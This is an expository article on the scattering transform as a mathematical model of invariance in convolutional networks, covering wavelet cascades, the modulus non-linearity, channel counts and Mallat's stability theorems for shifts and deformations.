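# Scattering transforms as a mathematical model of invariance in convolutional networks

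## What the scattering transform is meant to explain

A scattering transform turns an image, a sound or another signal into a set of numbers that changes little when the signal shifts or warps slightly. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat introduced it around 2010. It has the layered form of a convolutional neural network, the type of program that came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s. Instead of learning its filters from training examples, it uses wavelets, which are short oscillating filters that its designer fixes in advance. Because the filters don't depend on training data, mathematicians can prove how the transform behaves. Mallat and colleagues have proposed it as a model of how convolutional networks in general discard variation that is irrelevant to the answer while keeping what distinguishes one class of image from another.

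### Images, filters and frequencies

A greyscale image of 1000 by 1000 pixels is a list of a million numbers, each between 0 for black and 255 for white (the example is from CNRS News' *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science*, 2025). It is also a function x(u) that gives the brightness at position u. In the theory, u can be any point of the plane and the pixels are samples, because this makes smooth shifts and warps easier to describe. A sound recording is also a function x(u), where u is time.

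Convolution slides a small array of weights, the filter, across the image and records at each position the weighted sum of the pixels underneath. For a filter w,

(x ⋆ w)(u) = Σ_v x(v) w(u − v).

A filter with equal positive weights blurs the image. A filter with positive weights on its left half and matching negative weights on its right half outputs zero wherever the brightness is constant and a large value at a vertical edge.

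An image is also a sum of waves. For each frequency ω, which sets how fast a wave oscillates and in which direction, the Fourier transform gives a complex number x̂(ω). Its amplitude (size) measures how much of the wave the image contains, and its phase (angle) determines where the crests fall. Moving the image by c multiplies x̂(ω) by e^(−iω·c), a number of size one, so the amplitudes stay the same and only the phases change. A shift of one pixel changes the phase by 90 degrees for a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, but by less than one degree for a wave that repeats every 400 pixels.

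Convolution multiplies x̂(ω) by the Fourier transform of the filter, so each filter passes some frequencies and damps others. Blurring passes the low frequencies, which makes an image insensitive to small movements, but it also damps the high frequencies that carry edges and textures. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026), a mathematical study of which filters tolerate warping, states that the components that make a signal identifiable are also the most sensitive to movement.

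### What a convolutional network does

A convolutional network, an architecture due to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, repeats one kind of step many times. In the notation of Mallat (2016), in *Understanding deep convolutional networks*, layer j is

x_j = ρ(W_j x_(j−1)),

where x_0 is the input image. Each layer holds several images side by side, its channels; a colour photograph enters as three. To produce one new channel, the network convolves every old channel with its own small filter, usually less than ten pixels wide, and adds up the results. That is the linear step W_j. The non-linearity ρ then acts on each number separately. The usual choice is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

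Next the network shrinks the grid by keeping every second position or by pooling, which replaces each small cell of positions with a single value such as the largest or the average. Deeper layers therefore have coarser grids, typically with more channels, and each number in them depends on a wider patch of the original image. If every layer halves the grid, the width of that patch at layer j grows like 2^j. A classifier takes the last layer as input and outputs a label, and training adjusts all the filters to reduce errors on labelled examples. Mallat's 2016 review describes networks with more than a hundred million adjustable weights.

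None of this explains why convolutional networks work. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) asked why a network should have several layers, how many it should have, and how to choose the filters and the pooling. They observed that practitioners mostly settled such questions by numerical experiment.

### Invariance and symmetry

Part of any answer concerns variation that does not matter. A cat is still a cat whether it is on the left or the right of a photograph. Such variation can be described using groups. A group of transformations is a set that contains the transformation that does nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. The shifts of the plane form a group, as do the rotations about a point.

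A representation is any rule Φ that turns an image x into a collection of numbers. Let g.x be the image after a transformation g. Φ is invariant to a group of transformations if, for every g in the group, Φ(g.x) = Φ(x). It is equivariant if, for every g in the group, Φ(g.x) = g.Φ(x), so that the output undergoes the same transformation as the input. Convolution is equivariant to shifts because shifting the image shifts the filtered image by the same amount. *Geometric deep learning* (2016) warns that signal processing traditionally calls such a system "translation invariant", and Mallat uses "covariant" to mean equivariant.

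Averaging an equivariant output over all positions makes it invariant, since a shift only rearranges the terms of the average. But without a non-linear step, averaging discards nearly all the information in the input. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of networks built on symmetry, proves that a linear function invariant to a group can depend only on the average of the input over that group. For shifts of a photograph, this leaves only the average colour. Distinguishing a cat from a dog using the invariant outputs therefore requires a non-linear operation between the filtering and the averaging.

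So far the invariance belongs to the representation. The task has symmetries too. Let f(x) be the correct answer for x, for instance the digit that an image shows. A global symmetry of f is an invertible transformation g with f(g.x) = f(x) for every x. These are hard to find, and Mallat (2016) works instead with local symmetries. The function f is locally invariant to a group G if

for every x there is a C_x > 0 such that f(g.x) = f(x) for all g in G with |g|_G < C_x.

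Here |g|_G is the distance between g and the identity, which leaves x unchanged; for a shift, it is the length of the shift. The number C_x is how far x can move before the answer may change, and it can differ between images. This limit matters because a handwritten 6 can tilt considerably and remain a 6, but half a turn makes it a 9.

### Deformations, and the 1 that becomes a 7

Shifts account for little of the variation among images, because two numbers are enough to specify a shift of the plane. Handwriting varies in a much richer way. Two people's 3s differ by a warp that lengthens one curve and flattens another. A deformation of this kind replaces x(u) by

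x(u − τ(u)),

where the displacement τ(u) varies smoothly from point to point. If τ is constant, this is a plain shift.

The amount of warping therefore depends on the gradient ∇τ. Stretching an image 1000 pixels wide by one per cent from its left edge moves points at the right edge by about 10 pixels, but the gradient is only 0.01 everywhere. In general, a deformation multiplies the distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ‖∇τ‖ and 1 + ‖∇τ‖, where ‖∇τ‖ is the largest size of the gradient anywhere in the image. The warp is invertible if ‖∇τ‖ is below 1. For representations that average only over windows of width 2^J, Mallat (2016) adds a term for the displacement and measures the size of a deformation by 2^(−J)‖τ‖ + ‖∇τ‖, where ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement.

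Bruna and Mallat explain that a representation should be invariant to shifts but not to all deformations, because a suitable deformation turns a 1 into a 7. A representation invariant to all deformations would give both digits the same numbers, so no classifier could tell them apart.

Requiring exact invariance only to small deformations does not help. *Geometric Deep Learning* points out that small deformations do not form a group, because many of them in succession can add up to a large one. If every small deformation left Φ exactly unchanged, a sequence of them could turn the 1 into the 7 without changing Φ. The definition of local symmetry has the same problem. The label has to change somewhere in the sequence, so there must be ambiguous images where the definition fails, unless one excludes them from the problem.

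What Bruna and Mallat ask for instead is stability:

‖Φ(x(u − τ(u))) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ ‖∇τ‖,

with one constant C for all images and all deformations. A small warp may move the representation, but only a little, and a large warp may move it a lot. The one-per-cent stretch can shift Φ by no more than C/100 times the size of the image. Invariance to shifts comes along free, because a constant τ has zero gradient. The converse fails. The amplitudes of the Fourier transform do not change under shifts, and yet slight stretching can alter them drastically at high frequencies.

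### Why nearly flat is good enough

Stability still leaves some variation in the representation, and the argument needs a reason why that is harmless. The reason is linearisation.

A linear classifier, the simplest useful kind, computes a weighted sum ⟨Φ(x), w⟩ of the numbers in the representation and checks whether it is positive. The stability bound implies that Φ changes almost in proportion to a small deformation of the image, so the representations of the deformed images lie close to a flat patch around Φ(x). If the weights w are perpendicular to that patch, the sum stays nearly the same and the deformation has almost no effect on the label. Since w can be learned from examples, the designer of Φ need not know in advance which deformations preserve the label and which turn a 1 into a 7.

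Raw pixels lack this property. If a 1 drawn as a vertical stroke three pixels wide on a blank background moves four pixels sideways, it no longer overlaps its original position. The squared distance between the two images is then twice the squared norm of either, the same as for any two non-overlapping drawings with that norm. As the stroke moves, the image follows a sharply curved path through the million-dimensional space of pixel values, and a flat patch can fit only a stretch of it too short to be useful.

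*Recursive Interferometric Representations* (Mallat, 2010), the earliest account of the cascade, includes a small demonstration with two classes of signals, each made by randomly warping a template and adding noise. For the raw signals and for their Fourier amplitudes, distances within a class were about equal to distances between classes. After the cascade, the distances between classes were larger, and a simple threshold was enough to separate the classes. The signals were one-dimensional and made to fit the theory, so the result illustrates the idea but provides little evidence about photographs.

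Φ must meet two more conditions. First, it must keep images of different classes some minimum distance apart, since a Φ that sends every image to the same point is perfectly stable but useless. Second, the flat patches around different 1s must point in roughly similar directions, because a linear classifier uses a single w for all images. The stability bound yields a flat patch around each image separately but does not guarantee this alignment, so it has to be tested on real images.

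### The claim and where it came from

According to CNRS News, Mallat came to neural networks in 2008 through LeCun's results and noticed that the networks begin by computing something like a wavelet transform. The 2010 paper with the warped templates already compared the cascade to deep neural networks, though Mallat's version involved no learning. In the abstract of the accompanying talk, Mallat promised a framework for understanding and simplifying deep networks. Later that year, Bruna and Mallat (2010) applied the method to handwritten digits and textures in *Classification with Scattering Operators*. Mallat (2011) gave the main proofs in *Group Invariant Scattering*, published in a journal in 2012. The 2016 review extended the framework from shifts and deformations to whatever local symmetries a task has, including symmetries that act between channels, and applied it to networks with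 learned filters.

Over these papers the claim acquired two parts, and they are easy to run together:

- A cascade of wavelet filters and contractions (steps that never increase the distance between two inputs) has the wanted properties: it is invariant to shifts up to a chosen scale, stable to deformations, and still informative.
- Trained convolutional networks work in the same way. Their learned filters and non-linearities shrink the differences between images along the local symmetries of the task and keep the classes apart.

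The part about the cascade is mathematical, and proofs can settle most of it. The proofs hold for very broad sets of signals, but they contain constants such as C whose size matters in practice, and they do not establish how much of the information in a typical photograph survives. Measurements on actual images and sounds provide what the proofs leave out. Classification tests with no learned filters then show whether these invariances are the ones needed for real tasks.

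No theorem about wavelets can establish the claim about trained networks. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* argues that a short list of desirable properties essentially forces a scattering-type architecture, and presents this as a route from first principles to the structure of convolutional networks. This is a good reason to take the model seriously, but it does not show that training, which optimises accuracy rather than those properties, leads to the same computation. High accuracy from the scattering transform would not show this either, since two programs can reach the same accuracy by different means. To get relevant evidence, researchers can replace a network's learned components with fixed ones, one at a time, and measure the effect on accuracy. They can also examine trained networks directly, measuring their response to shifts and warps and inspecting their learned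 filters.

A scattering transform differs from an ordinary convolutional network in several ways. It takes outputs from every layer, not just the last, and its basic form never mixes channels, which ordinary networks do at every step. It also cannot magnify a small change in its input. Some trained networks do, and Mallat (2016) attributes this to linear steps W_j that stretch some inputs, an effect that compounds from layer to layer.

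Mallat has been fairly careful not to claim too much for the second part. He ends the 2016 review by calling its account of trained networks "only a framework", which did not yet include theorems on which functions such networks can approximate or whether training converges to suitable filters. In the CNRS News profile nine years later, he still described the properties of the deep layers as poorly understood.

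## How the cascade is built and why each step is there

Fourier amplitudes do not change when a signal is shifted, require no training and keep the high frequencies. However, a small deformation of the signal can change the high-frequency amplitudes substantially. Mallat's construction starts from this problem, and nearly every step after that fixes a problem introduced by the step before it.

### Fourier amplitudes under a small stretch

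The one-dimensional signal x(u) = e^(iξu) θ(u), where θ is a smooth bump, oscillates at frequency ξ, and its spectrum is a single hump at ξ. Stretching the signal by about 2 per cent, from x(u) to x(0.98u), moves the hump to 0.98ξ. If the hump has width 1, then at ξ = 10 it moves by 0.2, and the old and new humps still mostly overlap. At ξ = 1000 it moves by 20, twenty times its width, and the two humps no longer overlap.

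Two spectra of equal norm that do not overlap are about 1.4 norms apart. The stability condition limits this distance to C times 0.02 norms, so C must be at least 70 in this example. A stretch of 0.02 per cent at ξ = 100,000 also moves the hump by 20, and there C would have to be at least 7,000. No single constant works for all signals, so the Fourier amplitudes are not stable. While the humps still overlap, Mallat's formula for a stretch of size s gives a distance that grows like |s| |ξ| ‖x‖.

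The same thing happens in music. A sung or bowed note consists of partials, which are waves at whole-number multiples of a base frequency. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013) shows that a slight stretch in time moves the tenth partial ten times as far in frequency as the first, so the high partials of the original and stretched notes stop overlapping while the low ones have barely moved.

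Other simple invariants have the same fault. The autocorrelation, which measures how well a signal matches shifted copies of itself, contains the same information as the Fourier amplitudes. Images can also be aligned by shifting each one until a landmark reaches a fixed point, but Bruna and Mallat prove that distances between aligned images are at least as large, up to a constant factor, as distances between their Fourier amplitudes. They also object that the amplitudes discard too much information. A single spike and the sweeping tone e^(iu²) are very different signals, yet both have flat Fourier amplitudes.

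### Bands that widen with frequency

The solution is to group frequencies into bands whose widths are proportional to their centre frequencies. A 2 per cent stretch still moves a component at 1000 by 20, but that is only 2 per cent of a band 1000 wide. It moves a component at 10 by 0.2, which is also 2 per cent of a band 10 wide.

Andén and Mallat find that, for bands of width λ/Q around a centre λ, a stretch of size ε causes a relative error of order εQ, where Q is the number of bands per octave (doubling of frequency). Audio processing needs fine frequency resolution, and with eight bands per octave the 2 per cent stretch shifts frequencies by about 16 per cent of a band's width. For images, one band per octave is usually enough. There is little room for thinner bands, because *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* proves that if the width of bands in the plane grows more slowly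 than their frequency, as it does for the directional filters called curvelets, arbitrarily small smooth warps can push energy from one band into the next.

Filters with such bands are wavelets. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet,

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^(iξ·u) − C₂) e^(−|u|²/(2σ²)),

which is a wave under a Gaussian bump. Its real part is a cosine ripple and its imaginary part a sine ripple, a quarter of a wavelength apart. C₁ sets the gain, and C₂ is a small correction that makes the integral of ψ exactly zero. With their values, σ = 0.85 pixels and |ξ| = 3π/4, the wave repeats every 2.7 pixels, the bump leaves room for little more than one oscillation, and C₂ comes to about 0.13.

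Dilating and rotating this one filter produces all the others:

ψ_(j,θ)(u) = 2^(−2j) ψ(2^(−j) r_(−θ) u), for j = 0, …, J − 1 and L directions θ.

Here r_(−θ) rotates the plane by −θ. Each increase of j by one doubles the width of the filter in the image and halves both its centre frequency and its bandwidth. The directions need to cover only half a turn, because on a real-valued image the opposite direction gives the same amplitudes. (Bruna and Mallat number their wavelets by frequency instead of scale, so j runs the other way in their formulas.)

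These filters do not cover the frequencies around zero, so the transform also uses a low-pass window φ_J(u) = 2^(−2J) φ(2^(−J) u), where φ is a Gaussian with integral one. Convolution with φ_J averages the image over a neighbourhood about 2^J pixels wide.

Together the filters should cover every frequency without amplifying any. This is the Littlewood-Paley condition:

1 − ε ≤ |φ̂_J(ω)|² + ½ Σ_(j,θ) ( |ψ̂_(j,θ)(ω)|² + |ψ̂_(j,θ)(−ω)|² ) ≤ 1 for every ω, with some ε < 1.

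The expression in the middle is the total energy gain at frequency ω. Multiplying by |x̂(ω)|² and summing over ω gives

(1 − ε) ‖x‖² ≤ ‖x ⋆ φ_J‖² + Σ_(j,θ) ‖x ⋆ ψ_(j,θ)‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

The right-hand inequality makes the wavelet transform nonexpansive, because it also holds for the difference of two images. The left-hand inequality ensures that no frequency is lost, so x can be recovered from the outputs without magnifying errors much. The Morlet filters above satisfy the condition with ε = 0.25. Mallat's proofs assume ε = 0, in which case the transform preserves energy exactly. Cubic spline wavelets satisfy this assumption.

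### Averaging gives zero

Wavelets restore stability but lose invariance, since x ⋆ ψ moves whenever x moves. The obvious remedy is to average over all positions, and it yields nothing:

∫ (x ⋆ ψ)(u) du = ∫ x(u) du · ∫ ψ(u) du = 0

for every image, because ψ has zero mean. Averaging over a window instead of the whole plane leaves almost nothing, because φ_J passes mainly the frequencies that ψ blocks. No other linear operation can help, because a linear invariant depends only on this average.

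Mallat therefore puts a non-linear operation M between the wavelet and the average. He first considers a natural candidate, which fails because it commutes with shifts but not with stretching. The wavelet output is a fast wave multiplied by a slowly varying envelope. This M divides out the wave and keeps the envelope, using the phase of the output's Fourier transform at the band's centre to keep the result aligned under shifts. The average of the result is a constant times the Fourier amplitude at that frequency, so the original instability remains. Applying this M before or after a stretch can give results that differ by up to twice the norm of the signal, however slight the stretch.

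### Why the non-linearity is a modulus

To fix this, we require M to commute with every deformation, meaning that warping a signal and then applying M gives the same result as applying M and then warping. M then preserves whatever stability the wavelets have.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Maier and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Non-Linear operators for Geometric Deep Learning* that if M magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor and commutes with all smooth invertible warps, then M must be pointwise, meaning that a single function ρ gives (Mh)(u) = ρ(h(u)) at every position u.

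The core of the proof is a squeezing argument. Suppose two signals differ only inside a small ball. Warps can squeeze this ball towards a point while leaving everything outside a slightly larger ball in place. The difference between the warped signals then shrinks to zero, so the difference between their outputs must too. But M commutes with the warps, so squeezing doesn't change the outputs outside the larger ball, and the original outputs must agree there. The value of Mh at a point therefore depends only on h at that point. The rest of the proof shows that M turns a patch of constant value into another patch of constant value, by the same rule everywhere, and builds general signals from such patches.

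The theorem concerns real-valued signals, whereas wavelet outputs are complex. The squeezing step works for both, and Bruna and Mallat cite an earlier proof for their setting. The argument depends on the squeezed part losing its energy. The theorem fails if a signal's size is measured by its peak height, because squeezing does not reduce the peak. For example, replacing a signal everywhere with its largest absolute value commutes with every warp but is not pointwise.

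Many pointwise functions remain, including the rectifier used in ordinary networks. M should also be nonexpansive, and it should preserve the norm so that no energy is lost at this step. For a pointwise M, preserving the norm means |ρ(z)| = |z| for every complex number z. Bruna and Mallat write that only ρ(z) = e^(iα)|z| is then possible, with α a fixed angle.

The conditions on ρ allow choices other than the modulus, including the identity ρ(z) = z and the non-linear map that sends a + ib to a + i|b|. In Mallat's founding paper, the conditions fix only the size of the output, and Mallat chooses the modulus because it gives the most regular functions, with all phase variation removed. If ρ must also ignore the phase of z, the modulus is the only option, up to a constant factor of absolute value one.

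Ignoring phase is sensible because moving a pattern by a quarter of a wavelength turns the phase of its wavelet output by 90 degrees but hardly changes the amplitude. The modulus removes the fast wave and leaves the slow envelope, which has a non-zero average. The wavelets are complex so that this envelope is smooth. With a real wavelet, |x ⋆ ψ| would have a kink wherever x ⋆ ψ crosses zero, and kinks contain high frequencies.

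### What the average loses and the next layer recovers

The quantities |x ⋆ ψ_(j,θ)| ⋆ φ_J are the first-order scattering coefficients. Image and audio engineers had been using similar features for years. SIFT, a standard image descriptor before neural networks became dominant, adds up the strength of edges in eight directions over small blocks of pixels, and Bruna and Mallat show that first-order coefficients with suitable wavelets are equivalent to it. The mel-frequency spectrogram is the counterpart in speech recognition. Both use only small windows. Andén and Mallat put the usual limit for sound at about 25 milliseconds and show that a 190-millisecond window erases vibrato and the attacks of notes.

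A signal made of two waves shows what goes missing. Let

x(u) = cos(ξ₁u) + 0.5 cos(ξ₂u),

with both frequencies inside a band where the wavelet has gain 1. Each cosine is the sum of a wave of positive and a wave of negative frequency, each with half the amplitude, and the wavelet passes only the positive one. So

|x ⋆ ψ(u)| = |½ e^(iξ₁u) + ¼ e^(iξ₂u)| = |½ + ¼ e^(i(ξ₂ − ξ₁)u)|.

This equals 0.75 where the two waves are in step and 0.25 where they oppose each other, and it oscillates between those values at the difference frequency ξ₂ − ξ₁. For notes at 440 and 444 hertz, the oscillation is the pulsing, four times a second, that musicians call beats.

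Averaging the envelope over a few seconds gives a steady 0.53. A single note of amplitude 1.06 gives the same number, so the first-order coefficient cannot distinguish a pulsing sound from a plain one. The cascade therefore applies a second wavelet, tuned to 4 hertz, to the envelope. This wavelet blocks the constant part and passes the pulse. If the wavelet's gain is 1, the modulus of its output is steady at about 0.12 for the pulsing sound. The modulus is zero for the single note because its envelope is flat, so averaging this second modulus separates the two sounds.

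The same step works for any signal. By the Littlewood-Paley condition, the low-pass window and the wavelets together keep all the information in |x ⋆ ψ_(j₁,θ₁)|, so the new wavelet outputs |x ⋆ ψ_(j₁,θ₁)| ⋆ ψ_(j₂,θ₂) contain whatever the averaging removed. These outputs also have zero mean, so the cascade takes their modulus before averaging again. That average also loses information, which a third layer can recover.

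In *Notes and Comments on S. Mallat's Lectures at Collège de France (2020)*, Campagne (2020) describes a demonstration with a plain note, one with a sharp attack, one with tremolo (pulsing loudness) and one with vibrato (wavering pitch). The first-order coefficients showed the harmonics of all four, but the attack was hard to see and the tremolo and vibrato had vanished. Second-order coefficients computed from the band at 1977 hertz were large at the attack and at the exact rates of the tremolo and vibrato.

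### Paths, orders and the definition

Write λ = (j, θ) for the scale and direction of a wavelet, and U[λ]x = |x ⋆ ψ_λ| for one wavelet followed by a modulus. A path is a sequence p = (λ₁, …, λ_m), and m is its order. Applying the steps in turn gives

U[p]x = | … ||x ⋆ ψ_(λ₁)| ⋆ ψ_(λ₂)| … ⋆ ψ_(λ_m)|,

with U[∅]x = x for the empty path. The sequence matters, since a fine wavelet followed by a coarse one measures something different from the reverse. The scattering coefficients are the local averages

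S_J[p]x(u) = (U[p]x ⋆ φ_J)(u),

and the scattering transform is the collection of these over all chosen paths. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a recent study of textures, still uses this definition unchanged.

J controls the trade-off between invariance to shifts and information about position. The coefficients hardly change under shifts much shorter than 2^J pixels, but they still record where things are, at a coarser resolution. Mallat also defines a fully invariant version, which replaces the window with an integral over the whole plane.

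Most paths are not worth computing, because the modulus moves energy towards lower frequencies. In the example above, waves at ξ₁ and ξ₂ produced an oscillation at the much lower frequency ξ₂ − ξ₁. The width of a band limits how fast its envelope can vary, so a second wavelet at the same or a finer scale captures almost no energy. Implementations therefore keep only the frequency-decreasing paths, for which j₁ < j₂ < … < j_m. Mallat calculates that, for a single spike in one dimension, these paths hold over 99.5 per cent of the energy that leaves the first layer. In most image work, implementations also stop at order two, because higher orders carry very little energy on typical photographs.

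### The algorithm and its cost

For an image of N pixels and maximum order two, the computation runs as follows.

1. Average the image with φ_J and keep one value every 2^J pixels. This is the order-zero output.
2. For each scale j₁ and direction θ₁, convolve the image with that wavelet, take the modulus and keep every 2^(j₁)-th pixel in each direction. Average the result with φ_J to get a first-order output.
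3. For each of these envelopes, and for each scale j₂ > j₁ and direction θ₂, convolve again, take the modulus and average. This gives the second-order outputs.

Dropping pixels is safe because an envelope at scale j₁ contains few high frequencies. It is not perfectly safe for Morlet wavelets, whose frequency bands have long tails, so *Analyzing and Introducing Structures in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Oyallon, 2017) keeps twice as many samples along each side.

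The fast Fourier transform performs each convolution in about N log N operations. If the numbers of scales and directions are fixed, so is the number of convolutions, and the whole cascade takes O(N log N) operations. The shrinking grids reduce the work considerably further, since an envelope at j₁ = 2 has only a sixteenth as many pixels as the image. Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *Kymatio* (Andreux, Angles and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used software package that finishes each branch before starting the next, so it holds few intermediate images at once.

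### Counting the channels

With J scales and L directions, a path of order m needs m different scales in increasing sequence and any direction for each, which makes L^m · J!/(m!(J − m)!) paths. Take J = 3 and L = 8:

- Order 0 has 1 channel, the blurred image.
- Order 1 has 3 × 8 = 24 channels.
- Order 2 has 192 channels, because there are three increasing pairs of scales, (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2), and each allows 8 × 8 pairs of directions.

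The total is 217 channels, and a third order would add 512. Without the restriction to decreasing frequency, order two alone would have 24 × 24 = 576 channels.

On a 32 by 32 image the window is 8 pixels wide, so each channel has 4 by 4 positions, and the transform outputs 217 × 16 = 3,472 numbers, 3.4 times the input's 1,024 pixels. *Scattering Transform Based Image Clustering using Projection onto Orthogonal Complement* (2020) reports the same output size for these settings. With J = 5 the window is wider and covers the whole image, so each channel has only one position and the transform outputs 1 + 40 + 640 = 681 numbers, fewer than the input has pixels.

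### Part by part against an ordinary network

| Part | Scattering transform | Ordinary convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Wavelets, fixed in advance | Learned from examples |
| Non-linearity | Modulus of a complex number | Usually a rectifier (ReLU) on a real number |
| New channels | Each comes from one old channel | Each sums filtered copies of all old channels |
| Output | Averages from every layer | Last layer only |
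| Depth | Usually two wavelet layers | Many layers |

The difference in the last two rows of the table is smaller than it looks, because a wide wavelet can be built from a chain of small filters. The simplest chain replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their sum and difference, then repeats this on the sums, and each round doubles the width that a value covers. Oyallon uses this to rewrite the scattering transform as a network of J layers. At every layer, each channel passes through one small averaging filter and several small directional ones, and then the grid halves. The transform keeps only the paths that use a directional filter at most twice. The averaging filters carry the lower-order coefficients forward, so all the outputs emerge at layer J. After the first layer, the filters need to be only about three pixels wide, much like those of an ordinary network. The equivalence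 is only approximate for Morlet wavelets, which small filters cannot reproduce exactly.

The difference in non-linearity is slightly more substantial. The modulus and the rectifier are both pointwise and nonexpansive, and both make the average of a wavelet output non-zero. Campagne's notes use a rectifier in some places and a modulus in others to present the cascade. But the modulus combines two filter outputs, √(a² + b²), and when a pattern shifts slightly, a falls as b rises, so the result stays nearly constant. A rectifier applied to a alone gives a large value or zero depending on where the pattern lies, and it discards the energy of every negative value. A network can approximate a modulus by adding the outputs of several rectified filters.

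Scattering transforms also differ from ordinary convolutional networks in how they combine channels, and nothing comparable removes this difference. The channels of a scattering transform form a tree, in which each of the 192 second-order channels is computed from exactly one of the 24 first-order channels. An ordinary layer from 24 channels to 192 has 24 × 192 = 4,608 small filters, one for every pair. Without the connections between branches that these filters provide, no step of the cascade can compare the responses of two directions or two scales at the same place. Mallat's 2016 review begins with networks of this restricted kind because their mathematics is simpler. Campagne reports that, in the 2020 lectures, Mallat said the missing connections serve to handle symmetries other than shifts and deformations, and to learn the patterns that distinguish classes.

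## What is proved about translations and deformations

Mallat's 2011 paper contains theorems on how the scattering coefficients respond to added noise, shifts and warps. The theorem on warps is the hardest, and its proof reuses the ideas behind the other two.

Let x_τ be the warped image, x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). Let U_n x be the collection of all envelopes after n rounds of wavelet filtering and modulus, before any averaging, so U_0 x is the image itself. The squared norm of a collection is the sum of the squared norms of its members.

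### Noise

For any two signals x and y of finite energy,

‖S_J x − S_J y‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

A map with this property is nonexpansive, because it never increases the distance between two inputs. The proof goes through the cascade one layer at a time. Layer n takes in U_n x, sends averages to the output and passes the new moduli U_(n+1) x to the next layer. The wavelet transform, low-pass window included, preserves the norm, so filtering leaves the distance between U_n x and U_n y as it was. The modulus can only shrink it, since ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b| for any complex numbers a and b. Writing O_n for the outputs of layer n, we get

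‖U_n x − U_n y‖² ≥ ‖O_n x − O_n y‖² + ‖U_(n+1) x − U_(n+1) y‖².

At each layer, the squared distance between the outputs plus the squared distance passed to the next layer is therefore at most the squared distance that entered. Summing these inequalities over all layers cancels the terms passed between layers, so the squared distances between outputs sum to at most ‖x − y‖².

If noise changes an image by 1 per cent of its norm, the coefficients change by at most 1 per cent of that norm, for any depth and any J. The proof uses only the right-hand inequality in the Littlewood-Paley condition, so it also covers the Morlet filters. It does not require wavelets, and *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* notes that the result holds for other filter banks and more general non-linearities.

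Nonexpansiveness alone is a weak property. Moving the stroke of a 1 by four pixels changed the raw image by 1.41 times its norm, and this inequality allows the coefficients to change by as much.

### Shifts

Every step of the cascade commutes with shifts, so moving the image by c moves every coefficient map by c. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (Chew, Hirn and colleagues, 2022) states both this exact equivariance and the approximate invariance that appears as J grows. The invariance comes from the final averaging, because a smoothed map changes little after a short shift.

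Mallat proves that, for suitable wavelets, every signal x of finite energy and every shift c,

‖S_J x(u − c) − S_J x(u)‖ → 0 as J → ∞.

The proof multiplies two bounds. First, shifting an average by c changes it by at most a constant times |c|/2^J, relative to the norm of the function being averaged. Second, Mallat shows that the total energy being averaged across all layers, ‖U_0 x‖² + ‖U_1 x‖² + …, grows no faster than J + 1 as the window widens. The squared distance therefore shrinks roughly like (J + 1)|c|²/4^J. For a one-pixel shift, this expression is 0.06 at J = 3 and 0.00014 at J = 8.

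The second bound requires the wavelets to satisfy a technical condition, admissibility, which guarantees that each modulus pushes energy towards lower frequencies by some minimum amount on average. Mallat verified this condition numerically for a cubic spline wavelet in one dimension. The bound also requires that the signal not have too much energy at very high frequencies. For the remaining signals, Mallat replaces x with a slightly smoothed copy x′ and uses nonexpansiveness to limit the resulting error to 2‖x − x′‖. This shows that the distance still tends to zero for very rough signals, but does not guarantee how quickly. According to *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering*, Czaja, Kolstoe and Koralov gave a new proof in 2024 with weaker assumptions and a broader scope.

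For a cascade of fixed depth, things are simpler. No layer holds more energy than the image did, so m layers together hold at most m‖x‖², and the change under a shift is at most

√m · ‖∇φ‖₁ · (|c|/2^J) · ‖x‖,

where ‖∇φ‖₁ is the integral of the steepness of the unscaled window φ. This constant comes from Mallat's appendix, and for a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 2^J pixels after scaling it is about 1.25. An implementation that stops at order two has three layers of output, so a one-pixel shift moves its coefficients by at most 27 per cent of the image's norm at J = 3 and 7 per cent at J = 5. For the 1 that moved four pixels, the bound at J = 5 is 0.27 norms, against 1.41 for the raw pixels.

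Mallat proves that widening the window by raising J by one never increases the distance between the representations of any two signals. This helps when the two signals are shifted copies of each other, but the result also holds for images of a cat and a dog. Widening the window to gain invariance to shifts can therefore also bring different classes closer together.

Chew and colleagues extend the scattering transform to graphs and curved surfaces, replacing shifts with rearrangements of the points. Invariance in the limit then also requires the rearrangement to preserve the measure (the size or weight) of every set of points. Shifts of the plane always do this, but relabelling the vertices of a graph does not if different vertices carry different weights.

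### The theorem on deformations

For warps, Mallat assumes that τ has continuous second derivatives and that ‖∇τ‖ is at most 1/2, so no part of the image shrinks or stretches by more than half. The wavelets must be admissible. The wavelet and the window must also be twice differentiable and, together with their derivatives, fall off at least as fast as 1/|u|⁴ in the plane. Then there is a constant C, the same for all such τ and all x for which the sum below is finite, with

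‖S_J x_τ − S_J x‖ ≤ C · (‖U_0 x‖ + ‖U_1 x‖ + ‖U_2 x‖ + …) · K(τ),

where

K(τ) = 2^(−J) ‖τ‖ + ‖∇τ‖ · max( log(‖Δτ‖/‖∇τ‖), 1 ) + ‖Hτ‖.

The first term of K(τ) is the largest displacement divided by the window width. It arises from averaging over a finite window, and it vanishes as J grows.

The second term accounts for stretching. ‖Δτ‖ is the largest difference between the displacements at any two points, so the ratio inside the logarithm is a length, roughly the distance over which the stretching builds up to its full effect. The logarithm is a minor inconvenience. One can replace it with J, and for images confined to a fixed region it never exceeds a constant that depends on the size of the region.

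In the third term, ‖Hτ‖ is the largest second derivative of τ. It measures how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place, so it is zero for a uniform stretch and large for a ripple.

The sum over layers is awkward because it might be infinite. Mallat does not characterise the signals for which it is finite, though numerical experiments suggest that ‖U_n x‖ falls exponentially for a large class of them. Stopping the cascade removes the difficulty. Since ‖U_n x‖ ≤ ‖x‖ for every n, a transform with m layers, that is with orders 0 to m − 1, satisfies

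‖S_J x_τ − S_J x‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ K(τ).

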